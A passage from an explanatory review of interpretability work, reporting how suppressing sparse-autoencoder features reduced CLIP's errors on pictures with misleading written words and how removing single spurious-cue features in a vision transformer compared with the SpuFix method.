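They had more success with words written on pictures. CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the picture. Suppressing about 1% of the SAE features in the last layer raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. The written word raises the score of an incorrect class, so these gains don't show that the edit removed a penalty on the correct one.

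*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports an even narrower edit. For each of seven ImageNet classes with a known spurious cue, the authors examined a single picture, found the SAE feature for the cue (graffiti for "freight car", for example) and removed it. They tested whether the class's score still separated real examples from cue-only pictures, using the measure from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, where 1 is perfect.

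The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904. *SpuFix*, an existing method that analyses all of a class's training pictures, reached 0.917. Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

All seven cues counted in favour of their class, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on penalties. Overall accuracy could also hide a large loss in a single class, such as one that graffiti helps the network recognise. Checking every class separately, as Flovik did for Imagenette, would reveal such a loss.
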